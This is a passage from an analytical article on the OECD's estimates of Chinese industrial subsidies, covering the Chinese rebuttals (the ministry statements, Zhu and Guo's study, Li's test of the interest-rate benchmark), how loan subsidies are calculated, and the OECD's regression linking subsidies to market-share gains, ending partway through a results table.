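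Telecommunications network equipment, the other AI-related industry in the database, is less heavily subsidised than chips and ranked seventh of the 14 industries in the 2025 release. As in chips, tax concessions matter more than cheap loans. Chinese companies made half their sales at home between 2005 and 2022, compared with 4% for European companies and 78% for those based in Japan, Korea and Australia.

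One Chinese and one American equipment maker were among the 20 companies with the largest market share gains in the database, while a Finnish and a Japanese company were among the 20 with the largest losses. The industry is very concentrated, with a median market share of 11%, so each regional average can cover only a handful of companies. The OECD's regional groupings also vary by industry, which makes comparing the telecom figures with those for chips risky.

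### How unevenly companies receive support

The average for Chinese firms doesn't describe a typical Chinese firm. If nine of ten equal-sized companies each receive subsidies worth 1% of revenue and the tenth receives 16%, the average is 2.5%, more than twice what most of them receive.

The actual distribution is similarly uneven. The median subsidy in the OECD's 2025 release was 0.7% of revenue, but subsidies exceeded 15% in 75 cases, where a case is one company in one year. About 80% of those cases involved Chinese firms. These roughly 60 Chinese cases represent fewer than 60 companies, and some companies in aluminium, cement, glass and semiconductors received very large subsidies for at least four years. The release covers 132 Chinese firms, with up to 18 years of data for each, so the extreme cases make up only a few per cent of the Chinese records.

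The benefits of cheap loans are especially uneven. Across all companies, only about 40% showed any benefit, so the median was zero. The top 10% gained an average of 3% of revenue, and the top 1% gained 12%. Cheap loans make up about two thirds of the long-run average subsidy for Chinese firms, so a minority of heavy borrowers may account for much of that average.

Receiving some support is normal everywhere, but Chinese firms stand out for how much they receive. Fewer than 3% of the companies never received any, and about half received some in every year for which the OECD had data.

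### State enterprises

The OECD reports that companies more than 25% owned by the state received more grants and cheap loans, relative to revenue, than private competitors. They received fewer tax concessions, partly because they do less research and have fewer foreign operations that could qualify for local tax breaks.

*Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (Matsumoto, Papazian and Sauvage, 2024) compares the interest rates companies paid with the base rates for the currencies they borrowed in. Companies with less than 10% state ownership paid about three percentage points more than the base rate on average. Majority state-owned companies paid less than the base rate, even though they had more debt relative to their assets, which normally makes borrowing more expensive.

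One reason is that lenders expect some governments to rescue their companies. In 2020 the credit-rating agency Moody's rated State Power Investment Corporation, the Chinese power and aluminium group, six notches higher than its own finances justified because it expected state support. It gave Airbus, in which France and Germany each held 11%, one extra notch. Norsk Hydro, the aluminium producer, received none in 2019 although Norway owned 34.3% of it. State ownership alone therefore doesn't ensure cheap credit. A bank that lends cheaply to State Power Investment may be assessing the risk correctly, but the company still benefits from a guarantee that a private competitor would have to pay for.

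State enterprises are unusually common among the Chinese and Gulf companies in the database, so the findings on state ownership and on China are partly about the same firms. To address this, Matsumoto and colleagues compared companies within China and found that state enterprises received more than other firms there too.

This finding applies less to chips than to heavy industry. None of the ten largest chip companies in 2022 was 25% or more state-owned, although state investors have increased their stakes in some formerly private chipmakers, including China's SMIC.

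### Support from foreign governments

Because the OECD groups companies by where they are based, a multinational's total can include subsidies from several governments. This affects American chip companies with operations in Asia, as well as European, Japanese and Korean groups that the OECD says have received subsidies in China and the United States.

Suppose an American chipmaker with revenue of $20 billion receives $100 million from American authorities and $60 million from a Chinese city. The OECD would record $160 million, or 0.8% of revenue, for a North American firm. This is the right figure for comparing the company with a Chinese rival, but it includes Chinese money in the North American group's total. Because Chinese firms receive very little from abroad, the method tends to understate the gap between what Chinese and OECD governments give.

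The OECD also states that its results do not prejudge anti-subsidy investigations or WTO disputes. An importing country could not impose a duty to match the Chinese average of 2.5%, because that average combines many programmes and investigators would have to examine particular subsidies for particular products.

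## The Chinese case that subsidies are small and falling

Chinese officials rejected the OECD's June 2026 report within days, and the economists Zhu and Guo published a longer reply on 13 June. The officials argue mainly about definitions and trade law. Zhu and Guo use company accounts to argue that subsidies are small, shrinking and mostly paid to older industries.

### The official reply

The foreign ministry responded first. On 3 June, its spokesperson Mao Ning attributed Chinese companies' success to competition, innovation, global presence and a huge home market, according to Xinhua's *China's industrial subsidy policy strictly within WTO rules* (2026).

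A day later, the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said that OECD members use subsidies too, that China's subsidies comply strictly with WTO rules and that China has met its transparency obligations. It accused the OECD of loose definitions, biased sampling and arbitrary findings, and urged it to consult more widely, but gave no estimate of its own. It also wrongly claimed that the OECD attributes Chinese firms' gains in market share "solely" to subsidies. The OECD attributes almost 60% of those gains to subsidies.

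Compliance with WTO rules is a poor guide to a subsidy's size. The WTO agreement bans some subsidies, chiefly those tied to exports or to the use of domestic goods, and allows challenges to others if they harm another member. Zhou Mi, in *经合组织报告误读中企竞争力* ("The OECD report misreads Chinese firms' competitiveness"), proposes judging a policy by whether it follows WTO rules, whether it is transparent and whether it causes provable harm. These tests are sensible in a trade dispute, but the OECD was measuring size, and a subsidy could pass all three and still be several times larger than anything a foreign competitor receives.

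The claim about transparency is partly right, but the OECD points out that WTO notifications can be incomplete because governments disagree about what counts as a subsidy.

Chinese commentators also stress that other governments spend heavily. Xinhua's *OECD report utterly wrong on issue of subsidies* (2026) puts the European Union's subsidies at 1.44 trillion euros for 2021 to 2030, of which companies and other recipients had received more than 300 billion by 2024. Xinhua doesn't give these sums as a share of the recipients' revenue, so they can't be compared with the OECD's percentages. Xinhua also lists cheap electricity among the real reasons for Chinese firms' success. If the price is low partly because state utilities sell below cost, the discount is a subsidy that the OECD has left out.

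The Chinese government is open to some limits on subsidies. In the same week, vice commerce minister Li Chenggang told a WTO meeting in Paris that China supports talks on restricting subsidies that distort competition, according to The Standard's *China backs talks on fair competition subsidies vice commerce minister says*.

### What Zhu and Guo measured

Zhu and Guo work at the CF40 Institute, the research arm of the China Finance 40 Forum. The forum describes itself as independent, though its core members include government experts, and Guo used to hold senior posts at China's central bank. Zhu and Guo took their data from published annual reports, which other researchers can check, unlike MAGIC's confidential records.

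The study covers more than 5,300 non-financial companies with A-shares (shares traded on mainland Chinese exchanges) from 2018 to 2025. Zhu and Guo sorted the companies into a "new economy" and an "old economy", mainly by their profitability and their research spending relative to their size. The new economy has about 3,200 companies, in fields such as electric vehicles, batteries, solar power, computing and semiconductors. The old economy includes builders, utilities and transport companies, as well as many traditional carmakers and home appliance makers. Zhu and Guo then divided each group into companies with few physical assets ("light") and companies with many ("heavy").

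They argue that subsidies can explain the rise of China's new industries only if those industries receive a disproportionate share of the support and the support is large enough to matter. They conclude that neither is true.

Reported government subsidies to all the companies peaked at 227.2 billion yuan in 2022 and fell 22.6% to 175.8 billion in 2025, roughly their 2019 level. They never reached 0.5% of total revenue, and in 2025 they were 0.3% of revenue and about 7% of net profit. Around two thirds went to the old economy.

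New borrowing was even more concentrated in older industries. Construction, utilities and transport took on about half of the 10.6 trillion yuan of new interest-bearing debt, and 16 enterprises owned by the central government accounted for more than a third of it. Five industries that Zhu and Guo treat as typical of the new economy, including electronics and computing, took on 22%, although they contain 44% of the companies.

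The table shows how the four groups differed. Outside finance here means new equity plus new debt.

| Group | Debt that was short-term, 2025 | Outside finance raised as equity, 2019–25 | Subsidies as a share of net profit, 2018 | Subsidies as a share of net profit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New economy, light | 54.2% | 75% | 13.2% | 6.5% |
| New economy, heavy | 46.7% | 60% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
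| Old economy, light | 44.2% | 47% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Old economy, heavy | 37.4% | 41% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

Zhu and Guo think a bank that wanted to subsidise new industries would give them long-term loans, but these companies borrow little, and often for short periods. The light new-economy companies could cover all their capital spending from their own earnings. In 2025 their debt grew by only 0.4 billion yuan while their profits rose by 37.9 billion. The heavy old-economy companies borrowed another 897.3 billion yuan and their profits fell by 149 billion.

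The paper also covers 57 leading listed companies in electric vehicles, lithium batteries, solar power and semiconductors, whose subsidies peaked in 2023 and then fell for two years. The 16 solar companies among them lost 28.7 billion yuan in 2024 and 35.5 billion in 2025, yet their subsidies fell from 6.7 billion to 4.9 billion. That is fairly good evidence that governments did not use grants to cover the industry's losses, though it can't rule out help through loans or equity.

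In Yicai's *Subsidies Do Not Explain China’s Competitiveness* (2026), Guo says subsidies fell recently because local governments had too much debt to keep paying as before and the central government was trying to stop regions from outbidding one another. Guo accepts that subsidies "have mattered", but thinks that engineers, suppliers, competition and the size of the market now explain far more of Chinese firms' success.

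Zhu and Guo think China allocates too much capital to infrastructure and power companies with low returns, and that a more market-based system would strengthen the new economy.

### Why 0.3% and 3.1% can both be right

Zhu and Guo put subsidies at 0.3% of revenue for 2025, while the OECD's figure for 2024 is 3.1%, and most of the difference comes from what each of them counted. Zhu and Guo count the subsidies that companies report in their accounts, mainly grants, and exclude savings on corporate income tax and any benefit from cheap loans. They examine loans separately, by looking at how much companies borrow, and they reject the OECD's loan estimate because it uses the Loan Prime Rate. In BOFIT's breakdown, grants alone were 0.8% of the Chinese firms' revenue in 2024, so the gap is much narrower when similar subsidies are compared.

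The rest of the gap probably reflects the choice of companies. All the companies in MAGIC are manufacturers, whereas the listed companies include huge building contractors and utilities, whose sales pull down the average. In *中国の産業補助金と上場企業のイノベーション活動*, Zhang Hongyong (2021) studied about 250,000 subsidies to listed Chinese manufacturers and found that 97% of these companies received at least one in 2019 and that subsidies averaged 1.8% of revenue. Zhu and Guo's figure for all listed companies in 2019 was below 0.5%. Zhang's average seems to weight every company equally, which would raise it because smaller companies tend to receive more relative to their sales.

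More fundamentally, Zhu and Guo's data include no foreign companies, so the two can't show that subsidies are small by international standards, only that reported subsidies are a small part of Chinese companies' revenue.

The two sources also differ on the trend, and again both may be right. The OECD found that total support to Chinese firms was a larger share of revenue in 2024 than its long-run average, while Zhu and Guo found that reported subsidies had been falling since 2022. Their data include 2025, which MAGIC doesn't yet cover. The decline in new awards may be steeper than they report, because some grant income in the 2025 accounts may come from awards made before the peak.

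Leaving out tax concessions understates support by more as companies' profits grow. Suppose a battery maker receives 2 billion yuan in grants every year and pays tax at 15% instead of the usual 25%. If its taxable profit grows from 4 billion yuan to 40 billion, grants fall from 50% of profit to 5%, but its tax saving rises from 0.4 billion yuan to 4 billion. Its total support rises from 2.4 billion yuan to 6 billion but falls from 60% of profit to 15%, so the company depends less on the government even though it receives more.

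The carmaker BYD shows the same effect. Its reported subsidies stayed at around 2 to 3 billion yuan a year from 2018 to 2025, but fell from 58% of net profit to about 7% because profit grew more than ninefold. They also fell from 1.6% of revenue to 0.3%. BYD could manage without the money far more easily in 2025 than in 2018, but the government had not cut its support. Growing profits probably also explain much of the fall in the table for the new economy as a whole, since total subsidies to listed companies in 2025 were close to their 2019 level.

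### Who gets a disproportionate share

The new economy's one-third share of subsidies doesn't by itself support Zhu and Guo's claim that the share isn't disproportionate, because it has to be compared with the size of the companies receiving it. If the new economy earned 250 billion yuan in profit and the old economy earned 1,000 billion, a third of 100 billion yuan in subsidies would equal about 13% of the new economy's profit, while the other two thirds would equal less than 7% of the old economy's.

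The numbers in that example are invented, but the real pattern is similar. Zhu and Guo acknowledge that subsidies are a larger share of profit in the new economy and that their effect there is "not negligible". The share is especially high among heavy new-economy companies, where subsidies were still 17.3% of net profit in 2025. Chipmakers that run their own factories fit naturally in this group, and at SMIC, China's leading one, the figure was 22%.

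The paper's method of sorting companies also favours its argument. Profitability was one of the criteria for the new economy, which helps explain why new-economy companies earn more profit with less debt. A loss-making company in a favoured industry might count as old economy, even though subsidies keep such companies alive. Sorting by industry alone would have been a cleaner test. The sample of 57 companies partly provides that test, but it consists of industry leaders, and some of the paper's strongest results come from excluding the loss-making solar companies.

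The OECD's comparison also doesn't depend on new industries receiving most of the money. Zhu and Guo say the OECD's central argument is about emerging industries such as solar power, semiconductors and wind power. But aluminium, steel and shipbuilding are also among the five most heavily subsidised industries in MAGIC. The OECD finds that cheap loans go mainly to heavy industry, and the two sides largely agree on this. MAGIC doesn't cover construction, utilities or transport, which took on much of the new debt in Zhu and Guo's data.

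The evidence on finance does support the narrower conclusion that cheap loans are unlikely to have been a large subsidy for most light new-economy companies, because a company with little debt can't gain much from a low interest rate. For companies that do borrow, the size and length of their loans are weak evidence of whether the rate was below the market level, because a state bank could give a company a cheap one-year loan and renew it every year.

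New-economy companies raised about 3.7 trillion yuan in equity from 2019 to 2025. Zhu and Guo treat this as market finance, but their totals include investment from state funds as well as private investors, so some of the money may not have come on market terms.

### Companies missing from the mainland exchanges

Covering only companies listed in mainland China is a serious limitation for studying AI. Many Chinese internet giants, "such as Alibaba and Tencent", are listed only offshore, according to the fund manager Allianz Global Investors, quoted by the financial news site Disruption Banking. Both develop AI models and run large cloud businesses, but a sample of A-share companies excludes them. It also excludes companies with no listed shares, such as Huawei, which makes telecom equipment and designs AI chips, and young model developers that still depend on private investors.

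These omissions could bias the results in either direction. A large internet company may receive very little in subsidies relative to its revenue, while a start-up with almost no sales may rely heavily on subsidies from its home city. The study is therefore much more informative about Chinese chipmakers with mainland listings than about the companies that build AI models.

### Whether 147 Chinese firms are too few

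Zhu and Guo call the OECD's 525 companies, 147 of them Chinese, a small sample for such a consequential conclusion. The OECD set out to cover the largest producers in each industry, and it says its companies account for as much as 80% of global sales in some industries. The objection is therefore weaker than it would be if the OECD had picked the 147 companies at random to represent all Chinese manufacturers.

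Suppose that ten companies make 80% of a country's wind turbines and 200 small ones make the rest. Data on the ten would cover most of the turbines that foreign manufacturers compete with. Adding 100 of the small companies would make the sample eleven times as large but add only about 10% of the country's output. Zhu and Guo apply much the same logic in their own sample of 57 industry leaders.

The objection is stronger against broader claims. The OECD warns against applying its steel results to a "typical" firm, so phrases such as "Chinese firms receive" are too general. Results for single industries are also less reliable, because the 147 companies are spread over 15 industries, an average of about ten in each, and one or two very large companies could largely determine the Chinese figure for an industry.

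In *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick*, Li (2026), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes the stronger complaint that nobody can reproduce the OECD's headline numbers from public material. Li wants the OECD to clarify the boundaries of its sample and show how its results change under different assumptions.

The OECD does not appear to have replied publicly to the ministry or to Zhu and Guo. In its 2025 paper on the database, it had already listed sampling among the "most obvious" limitations of using company data and suggested that a variety of methods may be desirable. The OECD could answer much of the sampling complaint without revealing any company's subsidies by publishing how many Chinese companies it covers in each industry and their share of Chinese output.

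## How cheap loans are estimated, and the dispute over the interest rate

The OECD and its Chinese critics disagree mainly about interest rates, and a larger sample would not settle that dispute. About two thirds of the subsidies the OECD attributes to Chinese firms from 2005 to 2024 come from cheap loans. Companies don't report how much they save by borrowing cheaply, so the OECD has to estimate what a private lender would have charged them. That estimate depends heavily on the interest rate the OECD starts from.

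### The calculation

Companies rarely publish the interest rate on every loan. The OECD therefore calculates one average rate for each company and year, and compares it with an estimated market rate for the same borrower, the benchmark rate. The OECD set out this approach in a 2021 paper on 306 large manufacturers. In three steps:

- Effective rate = interest paid in the year ÷ average of the debt at the end of that year and at the end of the year before
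- Benchmark rate = base rate + credit-risk spread + state-guarantee spread
- Subsidy = (benchmark rate − effective rate) × debt

The base rate represents what a borrower with no risk of default would pay, and a spread is the extra interest a lender charges on top. For credit risk, the OECD uses the average difference in yield between corporate bonds with a given credit rating and government bonds, so a BBB company gets a larger spread than an AA company.

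The second spread accounts for state guarantees, including unwritten ones, which rating agencies reflect in higher ratings. If a company would be rated BBB on its own but is rated A because of state backing, the OECD adds the extra interest a BBB borrower would pay.

Suppose a steelmaker's debt rises from 100 billion to 120 billion yuan during a year in which it pays 3.3 billion in interest. Its average debt is 110 billion, so its effective rate is 3.0%. The credit-risk spread is 1.0 percentage point and the guarantee spread is 0.5 points. The table shows the subsidy at four base rates, with the company's figures unchanged.

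| Base rate | Benchmark rate | Benchmark minus effective rate | Estimated subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 4.5% | 1.5 points | 1.65 billion yuan |
| 2.0% | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 0.55 billion yuan |
| 1.5% | 3.0% | 0 | Nil |
| 1.0% | 2.5% | −0.5 points | Nil, or −0.55 billion yuan |

If the steelmaker's revenue is 100 billion yuan, its subsidy intensity from loans alone is 1.65% in the first row and zero in the third. The estimate varies this much because it is a small difference between two larger numbers.

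### Companies that pay more than the benchmark

In the last row, the company pays more than the benchmark, which the OECD could record as a negative subsidy or as zero. Its formula doesn't specify which, but its results suggest that it uses zero. The median loan subsidy in the OECD's 2025 release of MAGIC is zero, and it would probably be lower if the database kept negative values. A 2021 OECD brief reports the percentage of firms in each industry that have below-market borrowings, with a separate average for those firms, which is also consistent with using zero.

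Recording zero when a company pays more than the benchmark rate makes sense for a measure of support, since the company isn't giving the extra interest to the government. But it also keeps errors in the benchmark from cancelling out. Suppose two companies each borrow 100 billion yuan at a true market rate, and the OECD sets the benchmark half a percentage point too high for one and half a point too low for the other. It would record a subsidy of 0.5 billion yuan for the first and nothing for the second, although neither received any help. This can happen in any country, but would happen more often where the base rate is too high.

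### Other sources of error

The OECD acknowledges that its estimates are less precise when it doesn't know a loan's terms, and that it may find subsidies that don't exist or miss real ones. No internationally agreed method exists for making these estimates.

One problem is that the formula doesn't account for when in the year a firm borrows. If the steelmaker borrowed its extra 20 billion yuan on the last day of the year, it paid 3.3 billion in interest on 100 billion of debt, a rate of 3.3%. With a benchmark of 4.5%, it saved 1.2 billion yuan, but the formula still gives 1.65 billion.

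Older fixed-rate loans distort the estimates in a different way. A company that borrowed at a market rate of 2% in 2020 would appear to receive a large subsidy in 2023 if the base rate had risen to 5%, even though its lender gave it no discount. American interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023 while Chinese rates fell. This error therefore probably inflates recent estimates for some American companies and lowers those for Chinese ones.

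The OECD also generally uses one-year spreads, however long the company's loans are. Lenders normally charge more for longer loans, so the benchmark will often be too low for a steelmaker with ten-year debt. That supports the OECD's description of its estimates as conservative, but the effect could be small compared with the effect of the base rate.

### What kind of rate the LPR is

The OECD uses different kinds of base rate for different countries. For many countries it uses an interbank or similar money-market rate, such as Euribor for the euro, which reflects what banks pay for short-term funds. It may also use the yield on one-year government bonds. For China, its options include the Loan Prime Rate (LPR), the reference rate Chinese banks use to price loans to customers. If a company borrows in several currencies, the OECD averages the base rates, so the LPR applies only to a Chinese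 company's yuan debt.

Li objects that these rates belong to different layers of the financial system. An interbank rate is close to a bank's own cost of funds. A lending rate normally also covers the bank's running costs, its profit and some risk that the borrower won't repay. Starting from a lending rate in China and an interbank rate in Europe therefore makes Chinese loans look cheaper, even if banks in both places treat their customers the same way.

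Zhu and Guo similarly argue that the OECD treats the LPR as the lowest rate a good borrower could get, when it is closer to the average or the median. Both papers cite the Chinese central bank's figures for March 2026, when the one-year LPR was 3.0%. Banks priced 48.8% of new loans below the LPR, 9.3% at it and 41.9% above it, so the median loan was priced at the LPR.

The OECD looks at a company's average interest rate and credit rating, so it does not treat every loan below the LPR as subsidised. But because it adds spreads to the LPR, it can also find a subsidy in a loan priced above the LPR. For example, a company that pays 3.3% when the LPR is 3.0% would appear to borrow cheaply if its credit-risk spread were one percentage point.

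The problem is made worse because the OECD measures that spread from government bond yields but adds it to the LPR. Suppose the Chinese government borrows for a year at 1.5% and a company with a certain rating borrows on the bond market at 2.5%. The credit-risk spread is one point. Adding it to the government's 1.5% gives 2.5%, the rate investors charged. Adding it to an LPR of 3.0% gives 4.0%, which makes the company look as if it receives a subsidy of 1.5 points. The base rate should therefore be a government bond yield or something close to it. This seems to me the best argument against using the LPR, and it does not depend on how many loans have rates below the LPR.

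There is a practical case for the LPR, since the OECD chooses base rates partly by each country's practice and Chinese banks price loans from the LPR. But American banks also quote a prime rate, which is well above what they pay for short-term funds, and large companies often borrow below it. An analyst who used that rate for American manufacturers would probably find many more cheap loans.

The critics' figures from March 2026 are less informative about earlier years. According to Matsumoto and colleagues, between a third and a half of Chinese bank lending from 2010 to 2019 was at or below the official lending benchmark, compared with 58% in March 2026. The benchmark was therefore nearer the lower end of actual lending rates for much of the period MAGIC covers. Before 2019 the central bank published this benchmark, but it was still a lending rate, so the mismatch with interbank rates applies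 to those years too.

Zhu and Guo also compare company loans with mortgages. Chinese mortgage rates have been below the five-year LPR since 2023, and they argue that the OECD's logic would make this a huge subsidy to households, when the real cause is weak demand for housing. The comparison shows that ordinary market conditions can push a rate below the LPR, but not that those conditions explain the rates state steelmakers pay. A bank can seize a house if the borrower defaults, while a loan to a steelmaker may instead be backed by an unwritten promise from the government.

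### Li's test of the base rate

Li tested how much the choice of base rate matters, using data from 2019 to 2024 on companies listed in mainland China, in industries roughly matching those in MAGIC. The main sample was the 147 largest companies, matching the number of Chinese firms in MAGIC. Li used the same companies, measure of debt and simplified formula throughout, and changed only the base rate.

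The subsidy estimate based on the LPR was 16.7 times the one based on Chinese government bonds and 5.7 times the one based on SHIBOR, the Shanghai interbank rate. In 2024 alone, it was 17.9 times the government bond estimate and 7.4 times the SHIBOR estimate. The LPR also gave the highest estimate in every industry in a broader sample.

Li warns that the OECD's full estimate would not shrink by the same multiples, because the full method includes credit-risk and guarantee spreads, differences in loan length and unlisted companies. The spreads alone can make a large difference. Suppose two companies each owe 100 billion yuan, one at 1.4% interest and the other at 2.5%. The table gives their combined subsidy, with negative gaps counted as zero.

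| Method | Base rate of 3.0% (LPR) | Base rate of 1.5% (government bonds) | First estimate as a multiple of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 2.1 billion yuan | 0.1 billion yuan | 21 |
| Base rate plus spreads of 1.5 points | 5.1 billion yuan | 2.1 billion yuan | 2.4 |

Without spreads, the lower base rate yields almost no subsidy, so the estimate using the higher rate is many times larger. Adding spreads raises both estimates by similar amounts, which reduces the multiple to 2.4. But the gap between the estimates grows from 2 billion yuan to 3 billion, so the choice of base rate still matters a great deal.

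Accounting for unlisted companies could reduce the multiple further. MAGIC includes some large state enterprises that have sold bonds but no shares. If they borrow at exceptionally low rates, their loans would look cheap against any base rate.

As a rough calculation, if a company's debt equals half its annual revenue, lowering the base rate by 1.5 percentage points can reduce its loan subsidy by at most 0.75% of revenue. The OECD's estimate for Chinese firms would then fall from 1.6% of revenue to no less than 0.85%. The reduction would be larger if the companies owed more relative to their revenue, or if the two base rates were further apart. Li's test is good evidence that using the LPR raises the estimate substantially, but neither the test nor this calculation shows that the estimated subsidy from cheap loans would disappear with a lower base rate.

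### The OECD's case that state banks lend too cheaply

The OECD argues in its defence that Chinese state banks often lend at rates close to the base rate whether or not the borrower is risky. Matsumoto and colleagues collected the accounts of 24 major Chinese banks for 2010 to 2022 and divided their interest income from corporate loans by the value of those loans. The large state-owned commercial banks charged on average only 0.2 percentage points more than the official lending benchmark. The biggest banks in OECD countries charged much larger margins over their own base rates.

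This comparison also depends on the disputed choice of benchmark, because the paper used the Chinese lending benchmarks for Chinese banks and interbank rates for the others. A bank that lends at 3.2% charges 0.2 points more than an LPR of 3.0%, but 1.7 points more than an interbank rate of 1.5%. Some of the difference between Chinese and foreign banks must come from this choice, though the published averages don't show how much.

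The paper also has evidence that doesn't depend on the base rate. Chinese banks had a higher share of bad loans in manufacturing than in their lending as a whole, which makes it odd that they would charge manufacturers such low interest. The official figures may understate bad loans, because banks have sold some to state asset managers and placed other doubtful loans in a milder category called "special mention". Counting all of these loans as bad would roughly triple the banks' average bad-loan ratio, although many borrowers in the "special mention" category will repay.

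The Chinese government also influences lending directly. State entities hold about 64% of the assets of the country's largest banks. Regulators have used informal instructions, known as window guidance, to set lending quotas, and in a 2016 document officials called on banks to support manufacturing and the Made in China 2025 industrial plan. That year the China Development Bank, a state policy bank, agreed to provide at least 300 billion yuan towards the plan by 2020. These examples show that the government directs credit to favoured industries. They don't show what interest rates the banks charged, although a bank that has to meet a lending target will find it harder to insist on a high rate.

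The OECD's case also rests on guarantees. When lenders expect the state to rescue a company, a low rate does not reflect the company's risk, because taxpayers bear that risk instead of the bank. Using a lower base rate does not weaken this argument, since the OECD adds the guarantee spread to whichever base rate it uses.

Matsumoto and colleagues found that state enterprises in China also receive more support than private Chinese companies. Both groups borrow mainly in yuan, so a base rate that is too high would raise the estimates for both and could not easily explain why state enterprises pay less for the same risk. The evidence that some Chinese companies get preferential credit is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular national total.

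### Whether any Chinese rate is free of policy

Replacing the LPR with SHIBOR or a government bond yield would not produce a pure market rate. Banks set their LPR quotations as a margin over the central bank's rates. Many banks in the Shanghai interbank market have state owners, as do many of those that buy government bonds.

But central banks steer short-term interest rates in Europe and the United States too, and the OECD still uses those as its base rates. Comparability between base rates is a more useful test, and SHIBOR is closer to Euribor than the LPR is.

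If government policy makes credit cheap for every borrower in China, the interbank rate used as the base will fall along with companies' loan rates, and the OECD's method will show no subsidy. The LPR has the same weakness, because it also moves with the central bank's rates. It gives a higher estimate because it already includes a lending margin. But a low rate available to everyone would be closer to ordinary monetary policy than to an industrial subsidy, which under WTO rules has to favour particular companies or industries.

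The OECD could publish two estimates for Chinese loans, one using the LPR and one using an interbank rate or government bond yield. Readers could then see how much of the Chinese total depends on the choice of rate. The OECD did something similar when it estimated whether state investors were accepting unusually low returns on equity. It gave high and low figures using two benchmarks, a standard model of the return investors demand for risk and the average return in the industry.

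### The comparison without loans

Zhu and Guo go further than Li and exclude cheap loans altogether. This leaves Chinese firms with grants and tax concessions worth 0.8% of revenue, close to the North American total but still well above the European one.

A fair comparison also has to remove loans from the other regions' figures. Without the carmakers' rescue loans, the North American total of 0.9% could fall to China's level or below.

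The next table shows how the OECD's long-run multiple changes if only part of its estimate for Chinese loans is correct. The last column uses a subsidy rate of 0.3% for the least subsidised OECD region, which is the rate implied by the OECD's upper multiple of eight. The figures for regions outside China still include loans, so a fully consistent comparison would give somewhat higher multiples.

| Share of the Chinese loan estimate kept | Subsidies to Chinese firms, % of revenue | Multiple of North America (0.9%) | Multiple of the least subsidised OECD region (0.3%) |
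|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.4% | 2.7 | 8 |
| Half | 1.6% | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| A quarter | 1.2% | 1.3 | 4 |
| None | 0.8% | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The headline figure of three to eight times therefore holds only if most of the loan estimate is right. The weaker finding, that Chinese firms receive more than firms in the least subsidised OECD region, holds even if every Chinese loan was on market terms. That assumption is extreme, and Li accepts that some loans below the LPR may involve policy support.

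Tax concessions offer another check, because estimating them requires no interest rate. In its earlier sample for 2005 to 2019, the OECD put them at 0.75% of revenue for Chinese firms, 0.32% for firms based in OECD countries and 0.28% for Indian firms. These figures are hard to reconcile with the current database, where Chinese firms' grants and tax concessions together total only 0.8%. The samples differ, and tax concessions are hard to compare between countries with different tax rates, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. But both sets of figures make it unlikely that cheap loans explain the whole gap.

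### Why chips and AI are less exposed to the dispute

The base rate has a larger effect on subsidy intensity when a company owes more relative to its revenue. In Zhu and Guo's figures, the carmaker BYD had debt of 59.2 billion yuan and revenue of 130.1 billion in 2018, so raising the base rate by 1.5 percentage points could have added about 0.7% of revenue to its estimated subsidy. By 2025 its debt had grown to 110.5 billion, but its revenue had reached 804 billion, so the same change could add only about 0.2%.

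Heavy industry is more exposed for two reasons. According to the OECD, debt in 2024 averaged 31% of assets in steel and 32% in chemicals, compared with about 21% in most other industries. Many large producers of steel, aluminium, cement and chemicals also have weak credit ratings, which increase the spread the OECD adds to the base rate.

Chip companies borrow less, and most of the support MAGIC records for them takes other forms. The subsidies SMIC reported in its accounts came to 2.3% of revenue in 2025, down from nearly 5% in 2018. These subsidies don't depend on the OECD's choice of base rate. Even if the LPR added half a percentage point to the estimate for Chinese chip companies, it would account for only a small part of the nearly 10% of revenue the OECD found for 2021 and 2022.

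Young AI developers usually have little collateral and depend mainly on investors rather than bank loans. A data-centre company that borrows heavily to buy chips could be an exception, but MAGIC doesn't cover such companies. When a state fund buys shares in a developer, estimating any subsidy means estimating what a private investor would have paid for the same shares. The OECD says that judging an acceptable return on equity requires even more assumptions than estimating a market interest rate.

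## Whether subsidies explain market share gains

The OECD's claim about the effects of subsidies also depends on the disputed loan estimates. In its June 2026 report, the OECD attributes to subsidies 22% of the market share gains of firms that grew between 2005 and 2023, and 59% of the gains of Chinese firms. It calculates both percentages from an estimate of how much a company's market share rises when its subsidies rise. That estimate comes from its 2025 study *The market implications of industrial subsidies*, which analyzes the first version of MAGIC, with data up to 2022.

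### What the study compares

The OECD calculates a firm's market share by dividing its sales of a product, at home and abroad, by the sales of all the firms in the database that make it. Most shares change little in a year. The median change, up or down, is 0.123 percentage points.

In simplified form, the study estimates this equation:

Change in market share = β × (firm's subsidy intensity − competitors' average intensity) + firm effect + year effect + error

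The coefficient β is how many points of market share a firm gains for each extra point of subsidy intensity. Competitors' subsidies are in the equation because a subsidy gives a firm little advantage if its competitors receive the same. The firm effect gives every firm its own baseline, so a firm that always does well because of good managers or political connections doesn't count as evidence that subsidies work. The year effect removes shocks that hit all firms, such as a recession.

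Even with these baselines, a link between subsidies and growth wouldn't prove that the subsidies caused the growth. A government may give more to a company because it is growing, which makes subsidies look more effective than they are. It may also rescue a company that is shrinking, which makes them look harmful. Economists call this reverse causality, and the OECD tried to address it in two ways.

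The first is an instrumental variable, which predicts a firm's subsidies but affects its market share only through them. The OECD used the firm's subsidies from two years earlier. A firm's sales in 2020 can't have caused the subsidy it received in 2018, but firms that received a lot in 2018 usually received a lot in 2020 too. The method therefore uses only the part of the 2020 subsidy that the 2018 subsidy predicts.

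The second method is reweighting. The OECD used machine learning to predict each firm's subsidies from its characteristics the year before, including its industry, region, size, debt, profitability and state ownership. It then gave more weight to firms whose subsidies were far from the prediction. Researchers can learn more about the effect of subsidies by comparing two similar steelmakers, one of which receives far more than the model predicts, than by comparing a large state-owned firm with a small private one. Reweighting brings the sample closer to what a random allocation of subsidies would produce, but only for characteristics that the researchers can observe.

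### What the OECD found

The table shows the estimated percentage-point gain in market share from one extra point of subsidy intensity. The last column comes from a version of the equation with separate terms for the firm's own subsidies and its competitors' subsidies.

| Method | Own intensity relative to competitors' | Own intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 0.149 | 0.133 |
| Reweighting | 0.030 | 0.045 |
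| Ordinary regression on past subsidies | 0.012 | 0.014 |

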